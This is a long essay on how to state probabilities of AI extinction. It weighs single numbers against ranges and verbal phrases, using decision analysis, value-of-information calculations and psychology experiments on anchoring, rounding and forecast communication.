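In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander first argues that numbers communicate likelihood better than words. He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. "Very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto by then, which would only require everything to go right, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. If the experts invented enough grades of "unlikely" to separate these cases and taught everyone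 what they meant, they would have built a clumsy version of the percentage scale. A space agency might also plan quite differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, though "unlikely" describes both.

Alexander also argues that such numbers are useful. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that an American president will be impeached. An oil trader who cares about the answer will do better over the long run by relying on such figures than by adding five points to each or guessing at random. Alexander thinks a number that works in every way like a probability might as well be called one, though he offers to call it a "shmrobability" for anyone with a metaphysical objection.

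This second argument doesn't carry over easily to extinction, because the trader's confidence comes from Samotsvety's record on other questions. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment. He still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

Alexander also responds to people who hear a number as a claim to expertise. As Raiffa did with the coin and the fight, he gives the same 50% to heads on a fair coin, heads on a coin with an unknown bias, and either of two arbitrarily labelled outcomes of a hidden process. The 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and a listener who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. He notes that ordinary words work the same way. He answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, based on dozens of studies, and "no" when asked whether drinking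 monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it.

He then says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. This is harder to accept, because the probability depends on how the options are listed. It is 50% if the options are "destroys the world" and "doesn't", but falls to a third if "ruins civilization but leaves survivors" is added.

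The problem is worse with quantities, as Chandler explains in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Suppose a biologist knows only that a colony of bacteria doubles once every one to four hours. If she spreads her belief evenly over the doubling time, the chance that it is under two hours is one in three. But she could equally well describe the colony as doubling between 0.25 and 1 times per hour. If she spreads her belief evenly over that range, the chance of the same event is two in three. Alexander's case still holds, since he goes on to say that people know plenty about AI and about how rarely technologies destroy the world. But this problem is one reason some philosophers think ignorance shouldn't be represented by a single number.

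Karnofsky describes a way to reach a probability when you know little about a question. He imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He would never pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%. He says 50% "wouldn't be too crazy" as a starting point, and research can then narrow the range.

Attaching probabilities to predictions is the second of three habits that make up what Karnofsky calls the Bayesian mindset. People who adopt it tie their opinions to things they expect to observe, attach probabilities to those observations, and say how much they value each outcome. Karnofsky hopes that this will separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. He quotes a debate in the House of Representatives in which a Democrat talks about families in need and a Republican talks about the wages of future generations. He can't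 tell whether they disagree about what the spending would do or about whom to help. Arguments over slowing AI down have the same ambiguity.

Karnofsky calls himself an enthusiast, but he lists many drawbacks. Some good judgments are hard to turn into predictions, such as a hunch that a company with an odd reporting structure will run into trouble of some kind. He also describes "modesty probabilities," where a person feels that something is almost impossible but says 1% or even 10% because she doesn't trust her own mind with smaller numbers. He says the whole approach has little evidence behind it and a limited track record so far.

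### The case for ranges

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability. Economists now call the latter "Knightian uncertainty". Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes a similar view from John Maynard Keynes, who thought there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability" about the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention.

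Daniel Ellsberg found in 1961 that people's choices often reflect this distinction. In his example, which Chandler retells, an urn holds red, yellow and black balls. One third are red, and the rest are yellow and black in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win a prize if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is yellow. Most would also rather win if it is yellow or black than if it is red or black.

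No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Someone who prefers red to yellow must think that yellow has less than a one-in-three chance. Black then has more than one in three, so "red or black" has more than two in three, which is better than the exactly two in three for "yellow or black". People seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know. A defender of single numbers has to call this a mistake, but many people don't feel they have made one.

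The alternative is an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities. Elga, who rejects the idea, illustrates its appeal with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will also be toothpaste seems silly, and it seems more honest to give a range such as 10% to 80%. The philosopher James M. Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks that a range is the proper response to unspecific evidence. On his view, even a being with unlimited computing power and the same evidence ought not to settle on an exact figure such as 54%.

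Someone who answers "between 1% and 50%" when asked about AI extinction risk could defend the answer in the same way. She has no more exact opinion to report, so she isn't being evasive.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that people with probability ranges can't explain how they should choose. He imagines offering a person two bets on some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. She cares only about money and knows in advance that he will offer both bets. He offers the second immediately after she decides on the first, and nothing changes her opinion about rain in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

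A person with a single credence p in rain expects 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from Bet B. She wants A if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%. At least one of these conditions holds for any p, so she never turns down both bets. If her credence instead runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value over part of that range and a negative one over another part, so it seems she may reasonably decline A and then reasonably decline B. She would then get nothing, although taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5.

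Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all:

- She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. But then she values a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and if she is willing to be that precise about the ticket she has no reason to object to a precise credence.
- Declining A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she then wants B. But this means changing her mind about the weather because of her own choice, like a man who becomes confident of rain by putting on a poncho.
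- She could plan to take B if she declines A, or regard declining both as an irrational sequence of individually rational acts. But if someone had offered her B alone, she would have faced the same payoffs with the same opinion about rain. Elga sees nothing she cares about that could make it permissible to refuse B in that case and wrong in the other.

He concludes that perfectly rational people have single-number credences. He doesn't claim that only one number is correct given the evidence, so two rational people could look into the stranger's bag and give different numbers, such as 20% and 70%.

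Chandler replies that Elga's calculation treats each bet as if the other didn't exist, although the person knows that both are coming. Suppose she looks ahead and follows Γ-maximin, a cautious rule that compares options by their lowest expected payoff across her range of probabilities. If she has already taken A, adding B guarantees her $5, while A alone has an expected payoff as low as −$5 (at 80%), so she would take B. If she has declined A, B alone has an expected payoff as low as −$7.50 (at 10%), so she would decline it and finish with nothing. Her first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and zero. She takes A and then B, without narrowing her range or binding herself to a plan.

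Sahlin and Weirich also defend this rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong. Chandler shows that at least one well-known rule for choosing with ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, though the most permissive rules violate even that version. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise, that a rational person must accept at least one of the bets. His example is a good reason to avoid the most permissive rules, but it probably doesn't refute the use of ranges in general.

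Forecasters who give only a range still have to say how to use it in a decision. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the risk of AI extinction is between 0.1% and 5%. Under Γ-maximin, a minister deciding whether to pay for a measure that reduces the risk should act as if it were 5%. If the adviser raises the upper bound to 30% out of caution, the minister should be willing to pay much more. A more permissive rule, E-admissibility, allows any action that is best under some probability in the range, so it may often allow the minister either to fund the measure or to decline.

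That freedom worries some philanthropists. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post that links to Elga's paper and shares its title, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, welcomes Elga's conclusion for this reason. The writer wants to resist an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that we know too little about the consequences of our actions to have an impartial reason for preferring any of them.

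### Defining the event

Decision analysis is the applied side of this theory. Engineers and business schools developed it from the 1960s for choices such as whether to drill an oil well, which usually have to be made before the model is finished. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field, taught analysts to define an event before assigning it a probability. In his clairvoyant test, an event is well defined if someone who could see the whole future could say whether it happens without guessing or asking what the analyst meant.

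"AI doom" fails the test. "AI kills every human before October 2036" does much better, but the clairvoyant might still ask whether it counts if governments racing to build AI start a nuclear war. A forecaster can answer by adding a condition, such as requiring that AI systems acting without human orders did the killing.

Karnofsky applies a similar discipline to politics. Someone who says a spending bill is bad for America might mean that it will cause a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years. Trying to define the claim is useful even if the definition turns out not to be what she meant.

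Passing the test doesn't require anyone to know how the event would come about. Anna can change her account of how AI escapes human control every month while the event she is forecasting stays the same. People who ask forecasters to wait can easily confuse defining the event with settling the model behind the number. The definition needs to be settled before a number means much, but that may take only an afternoon, while the model can take years.

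### When a disputed estimate matters

Once the event is clear, an analyst asks how high the probability would have to be to change the choice. Let L be the loss if the event happens, C the cost of a measure against it, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. If the probability without the measure is p, the expected loss is pL. The measure removes rpL of that, so it is worth its cost when rpL is greater than C. The decision threshold is therefore

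p* = C/(rL)

The travel insurance is the special case where r is 1, because the refund covers the whole loss. Its threshold is 10/500, or 2%. Here are some thresholds for an AI safety measure, in units where extinction usually counts as a loss of 1,000:

| Cost C | Share of risk removed r | Loss L | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10% |
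| 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose two advisers put the risk at 0.5% and 5%. They will disagree about the measure in the first row, because its threshold lies between their estimates. They should both support the cheaper measure in the second row and oppose the less effective one in the third. Their disagreement affects only the first choice, so settling it before making the other two would waste time.

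Sensitivity analysis is a systematic way to check this. The analyst varies each input across its plausible range, holding the others fixed, and sees whether the best choice changes. The most disputed input is often not the one that affects the choice most. For the adviser who says 5%, the first measure is clearly worthwhile if it removes a tenth of the risk and clearly not if it removes a hundredth. She might learn more from studying how much risk the measure removes than from refining her p(doom).

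The loss L depends partly on values, and Karnofsky considers comparing very different outcomes the least practical part of his method. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future centuries could multiply L by a million, which would lower the threshold to almost nothing. Modesty probabilities then become dangerous. A person who says 1% only because she dislikes smaller numbers would be committed to paying for nearly any measure against nearly any imagined catastrophe. With a threshold of 10%, it hardly matters whether she believes her 1%, since it falls below the threshold anyway.

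### The risk with and without an action

The p in the formula is the risk *if nobody adopts the measure*. An overall p(doom) is usually an average over what the forecaster thinks people will do. The medians from surveys of AI researchers are mostly overall figures. Paul Christiano gives two figures for an AI takeover, and only the 50% that assumes nobody tries to prevent it could serve as p in a decision about whether to try at all.

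Two officials could agree on the overall risk and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both put the probability of AI extinction at 11% and see an even chance of an international treaty. The first believes the risk is 2% with a treaty and 20% without one, while the second believes it is 11% either way. If L is 1,000, the first official should be willing to pay up to 180 for the treaty and the second should pay nothing.

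Someone who thinks extinction is more likely can even have less reason to act. If extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units, a pessimist who thinks a measure would cut the risk from 95% to 94.9% expects it to save 1 unit. An optimist who thinks it would cut the risk from 2% to 1% expects it to save 10. If carrying out the measure would itself lose 5 units, the optimist should support it and the pessimist shouldn't. The choice depends on how much the measure changes the risk, which is why Karnofsky gives two probabilities in his example about a bill. Unemployment has a 50% chance of falling by a percentage point within a year if the bill passes, and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

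Each pair has to describe what the action would *cause*. Governments might sign an AI treaty only after a terrifying accident, in which case worlds with a treaty would be more dangerous on average than worlds without one. An official who compared the averages would conclude that treaties are harmful. He should instead estimate how the risk would change if governments signed a treaty in their actual situation.

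### What waiting is worth

Waiting is also an action, and analysts can put a value on it. Take the measure with C = 1, r = 0.1 and L = 1,000. Anna has two models of AI risk that she considers equally likely. One puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 5%. The measure would save 0.1 units if the first model is right and 5 units if the second is. After subtracting its cost:

| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 5% | Average |
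|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −0.9 | 4 | 1.55 |
| Learn which model is right, then decide | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |

Acting now is better than doing nothing, even though Anna's model is about as unsettled as it could be. Learning the truth first would be better still, because half the time it would save her from spending 1 to gain 0.1. It would raise her expected net gain from 1.55 to 2.0, so she should spend at most 0.45 to settle the question.

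It is an upper limit because it assumes a certain and immediate answer. Suppose the best available study would identify the right model only four times out of five. If it pointed to the low-risk model, Anna would still give the other one a 20% chance. Her estimate of the risk would be 1.08%, just above the 1% threshold, so she would act. She would also act if it pointed to the high-risk model, so the study could not change her decision and is worth nothing to her for this purpose. A study that was right nine times out of ten could change her decision, and would be worth about 0.2.

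The value of waiting also depends on the cost of the measure. At a cost of 0.1, the measure at least breaks even under both models, so Anna gains nothing by waiting. At a cost of 3, she wouldn't act on her present average of 2.55%, and learning which model is right would be worth 1.0, more than twice as much as before.

This slightly complicates Alexander's example of the three coins. If Anna has to make a choice today, only her average of 2.55% matters, whether it comes from one confident model or from two that conflict. But the difference matters a great deal when she is deciding whether to act now or wait, because if she were certain that the risk was 2.55%, she would have nothing to learn and no reason to delay. A forecaster who reports only the average therefore leaves out what a listener needs to decide whether more research is worthwhile.

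Waiting can also make the measure less effective, for example because companies have already built the systems it was meant to restrain. If waiting destroys a share d of the measure's effect, learning first is worth 2 − 2.5d on average. That falls to 1.55, the value of acting now, when d is 18%. Anna should act at once if she expects to lose more than that, and she can't make the comparison without rough probabilities from both of her unsettled models.

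## Experiments on numbers in reasoning and communication

Under decision analysis, Anna has a reason to write down a rough probability for each of her unsettled models. This reasoning assumes that doing so won't distort her thinking and that the minister she advises will understand roughly what she meant. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, but almost always on questions whose answers someone could check immediately or within months.

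### How hard a starting number pulls

Robin Hanson thought anchoring was the main danger of starting from an arbitrary figure. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune that was secretly rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number they saw, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

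The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, a ratio of about 36%, which psychologists call the anchoring index. It would be zero if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they repeated its number. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later found an average of about 49% for students answering general-knowledge questions. Experience doesn't help much. Estate agents who toured a house and read a false asking price showed an index of 41% when they valued it, against 48% for business students. The agents denied that the price had influenced them. German judges who rolled a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter gave sentences averaging eight months when the dice totalled nine and five months when they totalled three.

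Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. A replication project with 36 samples and over 6,000 participants tried four versions of the experiment and found strong anchoring in all of them. The evidence is weaker for numbers that people only see in passing and don't have to compare with anything. A headline about a 10% risk may therefore influence people's estimates less than an interviewer who asks whether the risk is more or less than 10%.

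If anchors affected estimates of p(doom) as much as they affected answers to the United Nations question, someone first asked whether the risk is above or below 1% and someone first asked about 90% would give estimates 32 points apart before either had considered any arguments. The 32-point figure is only illustrative, but anchors have the most influence on people who know little about the answer, and everyone who estimates extinction risk is in that position.

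Hanson advised people to pick their own number, which the wheel experiment doesn't quite test. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied starting points that people supply for themselves. When asked what year George Washington became president, many Americans think of 1776, know it is too early, and move forward, but they tend to stop several years short of 1789. Epley and Gilovich found that people adjust only until they reach a plausible value, so they settle near the edge of the plausible range closest to where they started. If Anna considers anything from 5% to 40% plausible, she may stop near 5% if she works up from zero and near 40% if she works down from 100%. She could do both and compare the answers to see how much her starting point matters. Someone who refuses to think in numbers also has starting points, but can't easily check how much they matter.

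### How far people revise

Anchoring would do little harm if people kept revising their estimates, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In experiments from the 1960s, Ward Edwards told people that he had two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue, and had picked one by tossing a coin. If 12 draws, with each chip replaced, gave eight red and four blue, most people put the chance that it was the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%. The right answer is about 97%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to revise as much as they should after one. In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake and revised too much, because they focused on a vivid detail and ignored how rare the thing they were judging was.

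Forecasters in tournaments have more time and better reasons to revise. The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments run by the research agency of the American intelligence services. The volunteers forecast, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants updated their forecasts about one and a half times per question on average. Pavel Atanasov and others studied over 400,000 forecasts from the same tournaments and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters either confirmed their first figure or left it alone for a long time and then changed it a lot.

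Hanson's discipline works for some people. But skilled forecasters may revise often because they follow the news, and frequent revision might do nothing for anyone else. The tournament questions also closed after a few months, so a forecaster who had been stubborn about Syria learned that she had been wrong and could be less stubborn about Ukraine. Nobody learns this way from forecasting extinction, so Anna can adopt the habit of small revisions but has no assurance that hers are going in the right direction.

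### Two procedures, two places for the number

Some researchers have tried to keep the benefits of numbers while limiting anchoring by controlling when people produce them. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants each make a private estimate before the discussion and another after it.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They recruited 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef, randomly divided them into eight groups, and asked them 14 questions about the near future, such as how many turtles would strand and on how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. For each question, participants gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, a format that earlier research had found to reduce overconfidence.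 They then saw how their answers compared with the rest of their group's, discussed the differences, and privately answered again. The researchers combined the second answers mathematically and waited for the monitoring data.

The combined answers almost always beat the individual ones, and the second round improved both. Part of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous language, since people who had read a question differently could discover this and fix it. That part ought to carry over quite well to AI extinction, because if Anna and Ben both say 20% but mean different events, they would find out during the discussion. The gain in accuracy is harder to transfer, because a group discussing extinction has no figure to share like a reef scientist's count of the turtles that stranded last year.

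There is also less evidence for IDEA in some fields than in ecology. Hemming worked on a case in which the Australian Department of Defence combined IDEA with another protocol to assess reliability. According to the report on that case, a lack of examples, and of evidence that such protocols improve judgments, is an obstacle to using them in reliability work.

Hemming and her co-authors on the reef study also warn against making consensus the goal. A participant who still disagrees after the discussion writes down a different number, and the average includes it. On this view, a group doesn't need to agree on how AI would kill everyone before its members give estimates.

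The mediating assessments protocol puts the overall judgment last. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Lovallo, Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, proposed it for choices such as whether to buy a competitor. In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say that the people in charge first break the decision into separate assessments. They judge each against similar cases where they can, keep the assessments as independent of one another as possible, and go through them one by one at the decision meeting before anyone says whether to buy. Kahneman told The Washington Post, in an interview that the NZ Herald carried, that an essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition".

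The reasoning comes from research on hiring. An interviewer who forms an impression in the first few minutes tends to spend the rest of the hour confirming it. In one experiment, Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson had students predict other students' grades. Their predictions were worse when they had interviewed the person than when they had seen only the person's past grades and courses. Some of the interviewees had secretly answered at random, and the interviewers still felt they had learned something.

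In the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to sort recruits. He told the interviewers to score six traits one at a time, then close their eyes and rate the recruit as a soldier. By his account, the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old overall impressions had. The closed-eyes rating did about as well as the sum, so intuition was useful when it came after the separate scores.

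This is the closest the experimental literature comes to supporting Yudkowsky's advice that a guess should come "at the very end", but the support is indirect. Lovallo and his co-authors took inspiration from the hiring research, which didn't test their protocol on company takeovers, let alone on extinction. The army learned within months which recruits had done well, but forecasts of extinction can't be checked that way. The protocol also calls for judgments about the parts from the start, often as scores. Anna could use it by estimating how likely companies are to build AI that can overpower humanity, how likely such a system is to try, and how likely people are to stop it, without thinking about the total until she had finished, but she would still be writing down numbers in the first hour.

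The two procedures are more similar than they seem. In the fuller version of the protocol, which Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein give in their book *Noise*, committee members score each part privately, discuss it and then score it again, much as the reef scientists did. An early number does the most damage when it is an overall figure and other people have heard it. The usual p(doom) meets both conditions, because it is an overall figure that podcast guests announce before discussing anything else.

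### Does splitting the question help?

Estimating the parts of a quantity first makes sense only if people can estimate the parts better than the whole. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in 1994 with 280 people, who estimated quantities either directly or by multiplying simpler ones. Splitting a quantity into parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For more ordinary quantities, it often made the estimates worse, because multiplying the parts also multiplied their errors.

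This finding may not apply to AI extinction, even though that risk is uncertain, because MacGregor and Armstrong's problems had parts that people knew something about. Someone who has no idea how many nappies a country uses each year can still guess the number of babies and the number of nappies per baby. It isn't clear that anyone knows more about whether a superhuman system would try to seize power than about whether it would succeed in killing everyone.

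Probability estimates can also depend on how an event is described. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. On average, one group gave natural causes a 58% chance, while others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to any other natural cause, a total of 73%. Naming the parts brought them to mind and made each seem more likely. A forecaster who considers engineered pandemics, automated weapons and a slow loss of control separately may therefore reach a higher total than one who considers "AI catastrophe" as a whole, even if both have the same information.

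Leaving parts out has the opposite effect. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people gave 7.8% to "all other problems". For another group, they removed several large branches, including the ignition system. Those causes now belonged under "other", which should have risen to 46.8% but rose only to 14%. Car mechanics also missed most of what had been removed. Forecasters have no experience of extinction, so they can hardly expect to do better at noticing a missing route to it.

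Both experiments suggest that Anna could check whether her estimate is settled by drawing a new diagram with different branches and comparing the totals.

### What readers take from words

People who distrust numbers usually suggest using words instead, but readers can misinterpret those too. Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, discovered this in 1951. His office had just sent out an estimate concluding that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

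Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what probability they had meant by the wording. They had worked on the sentence together and approved it, but each had a different figure in mind, ranging from about 20% to about 80%. This was an informal poll of a few colleagues, which Kent wrote up some thirteen years later, so it can't show how common the problem was. But it is some evidence against the idea that words are a safer way to communicate, since these were specialists who chose phrases for a living.

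According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favorable. The general who wrote the report had expected people to read it as "not too good".

Kent tried to fix the problem with a table of odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and so on down to "probably not" at 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" at 7%, give or take 5. The last two leave a gap between 12% and 20%, so no phrase covers the 13.2% from Anna's two-part estimate. Kent had started with eleven phrases but gave that up because he thought neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions.

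Kent also said that an analyst who can't give any odds should write only that the event is "possible", with no adjective. He hoped that a reader who saw the bare word would start making contingency plans, provided that analysts hadn't dulled his attention by reporting inconsequential possibilities. This is a respectable argument for withholding a number when someone thinks AI extinction can't be ruled out and has nothing to add. It doesn't justify writing "a serious possibility" to avoid stating an opinion about the odds, as Kent's colleagues had done.

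David Budescu and his colleagues tested this with phrases from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose rules for authors define "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In a 2009 experiment, 223 people read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Their answers also varied considerably with their politics and their views on climate change. Adding the numbers to the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers of all political views closer to the panel's meaning.

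Budescu's group repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages and reported much the same result in 2014. Other research shows that readers also do better with a list of phrases that psychologists have built from how people already use them. So an organization that insists on words can do better than the climate panel or the intelligence agencies have.

The climate findings need less adjustment for AI than most of the others, because they concern what readers think an author meant. Researchers can check that by asking the author, whether or not the event ever happens. If readers take phrases such as "very unlikely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than the author intended, an official who calls a 1% chance of AI extinction "very unlikely" will probably alarm people more than she means to, and one who calls a 95% chance "very likely" will probably alarm them less than she means to.

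### What rounding loses

Even if readers understood every phrase perfectly, having so few phrases might make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this effect using 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the band that a verbal phrase would cover, and calculated how much worse its Brier score became. For example, dividing the scale into "low", "medium" and "high" turns every forecast above 67% into 83.3%.

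These are the losses on the median question:

| Forecasters | Seven phrases, equal bands | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in each year. Rounding to two levels corresponds to writing only "we judge that it will happen" or "we judge that it won't", which the researchers say many official reports do, and it clearly wastes information. Rounding to seven phrases, however, barely worsened ordinary forecasters' scores, and Friedman and colleagues found that the seven uneven bands that American intelligence agencies now use worsened them slightly less than equal bands did. The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their scores were so good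 to begin with. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her Brier penalty is 0.0004. Rounding to 25% raises it to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as much but still a small penalty.

Once the researchers controlled for forecasters' overall accuracy, neither education nor numeracy test scores predicted whose forecasts lost the most accuracy when rounded. An hour of training, working in a team and answering more questions did predict greater losses. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven probability bands.

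The lowest band matters most for AI because it contains most of the estimates that people argue about. With seven equal bands, every estimate from 0% to 14% gets the same phrase. The two advisers who put extinction risk at 0.5% and 5% would both write "remote", and a reader couldn't tell that they disagree about the measure with a 1% threshold. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the paper's authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events.

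The results show this clearly only for the superforecasters. Within the lowest band, rounding made their median Brier score 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, it made the median score 0.5% better, and 7.5% better with logarithmic scoring, because rounding protected them from the heavy penalty for being nearly certain and wrong. On this evidence, the difference between 1% and 5% is informative when it comes from a superforecaster but may well not be when it comes from an ordinary forecaster.

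None of the people who estimate the risk of AI extinction can show a superforecaster's record on questions of that kind, though some have good records on short-term political questions. But the average forecast in Friedman and colleagues' study came 76 days before its question closed, and they say their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. The study is strong evidence that people can hold finely graded opinions about world politics, but only weak evidence that fine grading is justified in p(doom).

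The study probably understates the harm of using words, because it assumes that readers turn each phrase back into the middle of the right band, which the State Department's chairman didn't do. It also leaves out a possible benefit of words. Its forecasters all thought in percentages, and people who had to choose a phrase from the start might have formed better opinions.

### Do people judge worse in numbers?

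In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested that possibility directly. They put 35 questions about world affairs to 208 national security officials, mostly senior military officers, and to 1,561 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most of the questions were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants, chosen at random, answered in percentages. The others picked from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certainly".

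The people who used percentages had worse Brier scores on average, by 14% among the officials and 11% on the website. They were overconfident. Officials who used percentages gave estimates that averaged 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases, and the extra certainty accounted for the whole difference in accuracy.

This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's suspicion that turning a feeling into a number can do harm, but it has a few weaknesses. The researchers had to decide what probability each phrase stood for before they could score it, and under other reasonable conversions the gap shrank to between 4% and 8%. The gap also came mostly from the worst participants, and among people whose scores were better than the median, there was no significant difference between numbers and phrases. Finally, the percentage scale allowed more extreme answers. Someone who felt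 nearly sure could write 99%, while the highest phrase covered everything above 86%.

The finding fits the rounding study better than it first appears to. In both studies, ordinary people made errors near 0% and 100%, and a coarser scale partly corrected those errors. Extinction estimates of 0.1% and 99.5% fall in these ranges.

Short training reduces the problem. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group, over four years of the same tournaments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. So the problem Yudkowsky complains about, that most people lack elementary training in calibration, takes little time to work on.

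It is unclear whether the training would improve a p(doom), because much of its effect is to make people less certain. After two minutes of it, Yann LeCun and Nate Soares might both move toward the middle, and at least one of them would move further from the truth. Scores on a hundred questions about current affairs can show the average gain, but a p(doom) answers a single question that has no score. Anna can only reason that a habit that makes most people more accurate on other questions will probably do so on this one.

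### Does a number make weak evidence look strong?

Yudkowsky worried about the "air of authority" that numbers gave to the argument about the collider, and American intelligence agencies have defended using phrases instead by arguing that numbers would imply too much rigor. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser predicted that if numbers do create an illusion of rigor, readers should be more willing to act, or at least less interested in gathering more information.

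In the experiment, 208 officials and 1,458 people on Mechanical Turk read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Another 199 officials read only the rescue proposal. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound and "very likely" that soldiers could get them out alive if they were there. Other participants read the same story with 65% and 80% in place of those phrases. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

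The numbers made people more cautious. Support on Mechanical Turk was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with phrases. In the group of 199 officials, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the group of 208 officials, support was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance. Numbers did not consistently make people keener to act in any scenario.

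So the simplest form of the worry is probably wrong, at least for decisions like these, but it isn't obvious why the numbers had this effect. Readers may have thought more carefully. They may also have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%, so that the number was worse news. Readers can also multiply numbers. The chance that the hostages were there and came out alive was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, and someone who read "likely" and "very likely" might not notice that the odds were close to even. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people weighed the risks better or just disliked acting on figures.

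Every reader of the story also saw a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and were based on incomplete information. People who quote a p(doom) often leave out that warning. The experiment shows that numbers needn't mislead people who have just read such a warning, but it didn't test the effect of numbers on people who haven't.

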